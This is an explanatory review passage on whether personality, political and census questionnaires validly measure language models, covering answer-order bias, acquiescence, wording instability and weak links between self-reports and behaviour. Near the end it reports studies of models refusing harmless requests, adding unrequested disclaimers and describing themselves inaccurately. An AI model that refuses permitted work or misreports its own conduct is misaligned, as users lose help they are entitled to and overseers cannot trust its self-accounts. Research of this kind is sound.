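A clearer name can also be broader than what the test measured. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the ability itself, so a high score on mathematics problems becomes evidence of "mathematical reasoning". Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A system could understand and solve every problem on it but still make mistakes with larger numbers.

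Combining many benchmarks can reduce the influence of errors in any one of them, but researchers still have to name what the combined result measures. Kearns examined statistical methods for identifying a few underlying abilities behind a large set of scores. Some of the "abilities" identified this way mostly measured model size.

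## Personality and political questionnaires given to language models

Most of the tests in the previous section had right answers. Researchers also give language models questionnaires about personality, politics and values, whose answers should describe the respondent. Developers train chatbots to have a particular character, and a questionnaire is an easy way to check the result. A chatbot's political slant could influence millions of users. Some social scientists also hope that models can replace human respondents.

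Psychologists wrote most of these questionnaires for people. Many personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One item for conscientiousness is "I get chores done right away", which respondents typically rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

A person who agrees is describing what they do at home, accurately or not. A language model has no home and no chores, so its "agree" could report several things:

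| What "agree" could report | What a tester could check |
|---|---|
| A habit, such as finishing requested work without delay | Does the model behave this way in other tasks? |
| A role, such as that of a helpful assistant | Does the answer change when the prompt describes another character? |
| The commonest answer in the training text | Does the answer change when the item no longer resembles a published questionnaire? |
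| A preference for one option | Does the model also agree with "I put off my chores"? |

The first is closest to what psychologists mean by a trait. A role might also count if the model kept to it in its other work.

Even when psychologists give a questionnaire to a new group of humans, they check for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, complain that researchers have often skipped this check for models. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it an "ontological error" to treat a model's results on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits.

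### Answers that ignore the question

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions covered the respondent's sex and health insurance, and whether they had given birth in the past year, among other topics. None of these questions has a literal answer for a model. The researchers compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it.

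Americans split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most answer "no" to the one about giving birth. The models' probabilities were about equally spread out on both questions. These probabilities depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and were often higher for whichever answer was labelled A. Reversing the options for sex could change whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population.

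Averaging over different answer orders removes this bias. Models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) then gave nearly the same probability to every answer. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that ignores the questions can mislead researchers who want to know whose opinions it represents. Suppose 55% of one group and 90% of another answer "yes" to a question. A model that answers "yes" and "no" 50% of the time each, whatever the question, will seem to represent the first group better. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys, where models appeared closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

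Personality questionnaires can expose such biases by including opposite items. A model that answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 for extraversion on the first item and, after the tester reverses the scale, 2 on the second. Sühr and colleagues calculated this difference over a 50-item questionnaire. It averaged about zero among a million people, but was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. About one person in nine had a larger difference than GPT-4.

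Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, repeated this kind of test with 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. Let *F* be the average answer to items such as "I worry about things" and *R* the average answer to opposite items such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, they estimated:

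trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

A person with *F* = 4 and *R* = 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1.

People who agreed more with the worry items tended to agree less with items describing the opposite, with a correlation of −0.82. Among models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one set tended to agree more with the other too. If the trait varies independently of bias (the tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content), bias accounts for a share (1 + *r*)/2 of the differences between respondents, where *r* is this correlation. That share is 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

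Some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing, so a general tendency to please the user can't explain the bias. The bias was also weaker in the ten commercial models, averaging 0.23 across the scales and tasks Meyer and colleagues compared, against 0.48 in the 46 open models. The open models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the 81–90% figure applies mainly to models smaller than the ones most people use.

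Models may also favour answers that make a respondent look good. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found such a bias in GPT-4's Big Five answers. The bias fell from 0.81 points to 0.38 when every item was reverse-coded, so roughly half of it seems to have depended on the direction of the wording.

### The Political Compass Test

Respondents to the Political Compass Test agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", with no neutral option. Their answers determine their position on a chart that runs from left to right on economic issues and from libertarian to authoritarian on social issues.

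*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had pressed models to pick an option. When ten models were given the test without this pressure, four never chose an option, and the model that chose most often did so only 76% of the time. Of 100 sampled responses that did not count as valid answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

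Pressing the models to choose an option affected them differently. The GPT-3.5 models chose one at least 81% of the time when told to. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to choose but stopped complying when the prompt added "or I will lose my job".

Röttger and colleagues then reworded the opening question in ten ways, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". When asked for its "thoughts", GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral, but it disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. A model's most extreme positions on the chart were farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020. People's opinions also depend on wording, as the surveys on evolution showed, but Röttger and colleagues consider the models far less stable.

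Both models did stay in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test partly on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean in the same direction on different political questionnaires. This is a reasonable defence of using the test to compare the general direction of models' answers, but not of treating their exact positions as meaningful.

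The format may even affect which way a model appears to lean politically. Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write opinion pieces, blog posts and similar texts that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral with 23. About two-thirds of the changes on economic questions were to the right. But no statement changed from disagreement to agreement, so the format probably affected how readily the models agreed with statements in general, and the political shift may be a side effect of that.

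### Answering as someone else

The best evidence in favour of personality questionnaires comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44, using 1,250 variations of the prompt. Each prompt described a person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli.

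If both questionnaires measure the same traits, a prompt that raises extraversion on one should raise it on the other. In models without instruction tuning, the average correlation between the two scores for the same trait was close to zero. It was much higher in instruction-tuned models and generally rose with size, reaching 0.90 in GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM model.

Serapio-García and colleagues then told four models to play characters with particular traits and write social media posts as those characters. Separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. These ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in research on people. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, still concludes that some models give reliable and valid results under specific prompts.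 *MindShift* (2025) makes a similar case for a clinical questionnaire, the MMPI. Prompts that described more or less of a trait moved large models' scores in the expected direction at least 95% of the time.

These results are good evidence that capable models understand the items. To score low on conscientiousness when playing a lazy character, a model has to connect laziness with putting off chores. But the instruction to play the character shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts. An actor could fill in a questionnaire as Scrooge and then write a diary as Scrooge, and the two would match without telling us anything about the actor.

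Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency between models' answers on questionnaires with equal numbers of opposite items. This is also compatible with the high reliability, because they compared different models without assigned characters, while Serapio-García and colleagues compared characters played by the same model.

Models don't always answer as people do, even when given a role. When Sühr and colleagues gave three models 100 short character descriptions, the answers did not group into five separate traits as people's answers do, although GPT-4's came closest. Standard reliability scores still looked acceptable. Meyer and colleagues show that this can happen when all the items are worded in the same direction, because a model that agrees with everything then looks perfectly consistent.

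### Comparing answers with behaviour

A questionnaire is more useful if it predicts what a model does when nobody has assigned it a character, but several studies from 2025 suggest that it rarely does. In *The Personality Illusion*, the traits that small and medium-sized models reported predicted their behaviour in five tasks hardly better than chance, and those reported by some of the largest models did only modestly better. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* found large gaps between six models' stated values and their actions. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with their responses to everyday requests, and found that items for the same trait or value correlated only in the questionnaires.

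The questionnaires may be too broad. Even in people, a Big Five trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared Big Five items with questions about the exact behaviour it was testing. For example, instead of rating "I see myself as someone who is cautious", a model rated its intention to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

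Researchers tested 11 models under slightly different settings and checked whether settings that changed a model's answers also changed its behaviour. For the first three behaviours in the table, the best Big Five correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07. The table shows the correlations for the specific questions.

| Behaviour | Questions and task in the same chat | Separate chats |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
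| Going along with others' opinions | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Being honest about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same chat, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, so they may influence what it does next. This seems to explain why the result for going along with others disappeared in separate chats. Overall, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation. The result in the last row is stable but in the wrong direction, because stronger intentions to avoid stereotypes went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking the questions and testing the behaviour in separate chats, since a deployed chatbot usually hasn't filled in a questionnaire right before it is used.

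### Items about what chatbots do

Questionnaire items about a chatbot's own work might predict its behaviour better than items about chores and parties, which models don't have. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this with 300 items on behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The models also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses.

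The answers formed five stable factors, such as caution and wordiness, but the average correlation between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings was only 0.09. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. People's ratings correlated with ratings by other AI systems at 0.51 on average, so they were not just noise.

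Wordiness had the highest score, at 0.40, though with only 25 models this could be chance. The estimate for the average is more precise, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval is 0.18. Replacing the human vocabulary evidently isn't enough to make a model's self-description a good guide to its behaviour.

Another explanation is that a model may describe itself wrongly even when it understands an item about disclaimers and the format isn't the problem. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as good assistants without making them behave that way.

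### Format or meaning?

Only some of these problems come from mismatched terms. Moving an answer from A to B, or asking for a "view" instead of "thoughts", hardly changes what the item means, so the resulting changes in a model's answers come from the format. When a model agrees with both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted", that also suggests a format effect, since a respondent to whom neither word applies could choose the middle of the scale.

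Many political statements don't depend on the respondent having a human life either. A model can assess whether freer markets make people freer without owning anything. It can also assess "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men", a statement from a questionnaire on sexism. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) compared models' answers to that questionnaire with the reference letters they wrote for students. It reports that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality were weakly or even negatively related to the models' behaviour. Items can therefore fail to predict behaviour even when their subject makes sense for a model.

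In the questionnaire item "I get chores done right away", the word most open to misunderstanding is probably "I". When a model is playing a role, "I" refers to the character, and the item has its ordinary meaning. Without a role, the model might take "chores" to mean users' requests, answer as a typical person would, or treat the item as meaningless. The models that told Röttger and colleagues they had no opinions may have been repeating a phrase learned in training rather than pointing out this problem.

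Some researchers now try to remove the mismatch. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) uses mostly new items, because many old ones, such as "keeps things neat and tidy", don't transfer to machines. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) lets models answer "N/A" when an item has no stable counterpart for an AI system. The option distinguishes "does not apply" from a neutral answer, but two models may still differ in what they treat as a counterpart to chores.

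When an item doesn't apply to a model, the order or labels of the options may determine its answer, much as question format swayed AI researchers who had no settled forecast. This could partly explain the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. They also found the bias in choices between lotteries, which don't require a body or home, but a cash prize may also mean little to a model.

A direct test would keep the format fixed and compare items that depend on human life to different degrees. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) provides a seven-point scale for this, from items that need no human body or social life to items that make no sense without them. If the bias were much stronger for items at the upper end, their meaning would be part of the cause. Contreras's results show that format would still matter at the lower end, since rating scales and multiple-choice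 scenarios about the same chatbot behaviours ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders.

### What still holds for newer models

The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite items, while newer models show a weaker bias that can be towards either agreeing or disagreeing. In commercial models, this bias was about as small as in a typical person for agreeableness and conscientiousness, but roughly twice as large as in a typical person for openness and extraversion. The newer results are also consistent with the finding that larger, instruction-tuned models answer more coherently, but models' answers are still only weakly linked to their behaviour.

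Models may have become less reluctant to answer. Each of the 25 models Contreras tested refused fewer than 0.1% of the items, though those items were about chatbot behaviour, not politics. The nearly uniform answers to census questions come from models no newer than Llama 3, and instruction tuning had already brought the largest of them closer to the census results.
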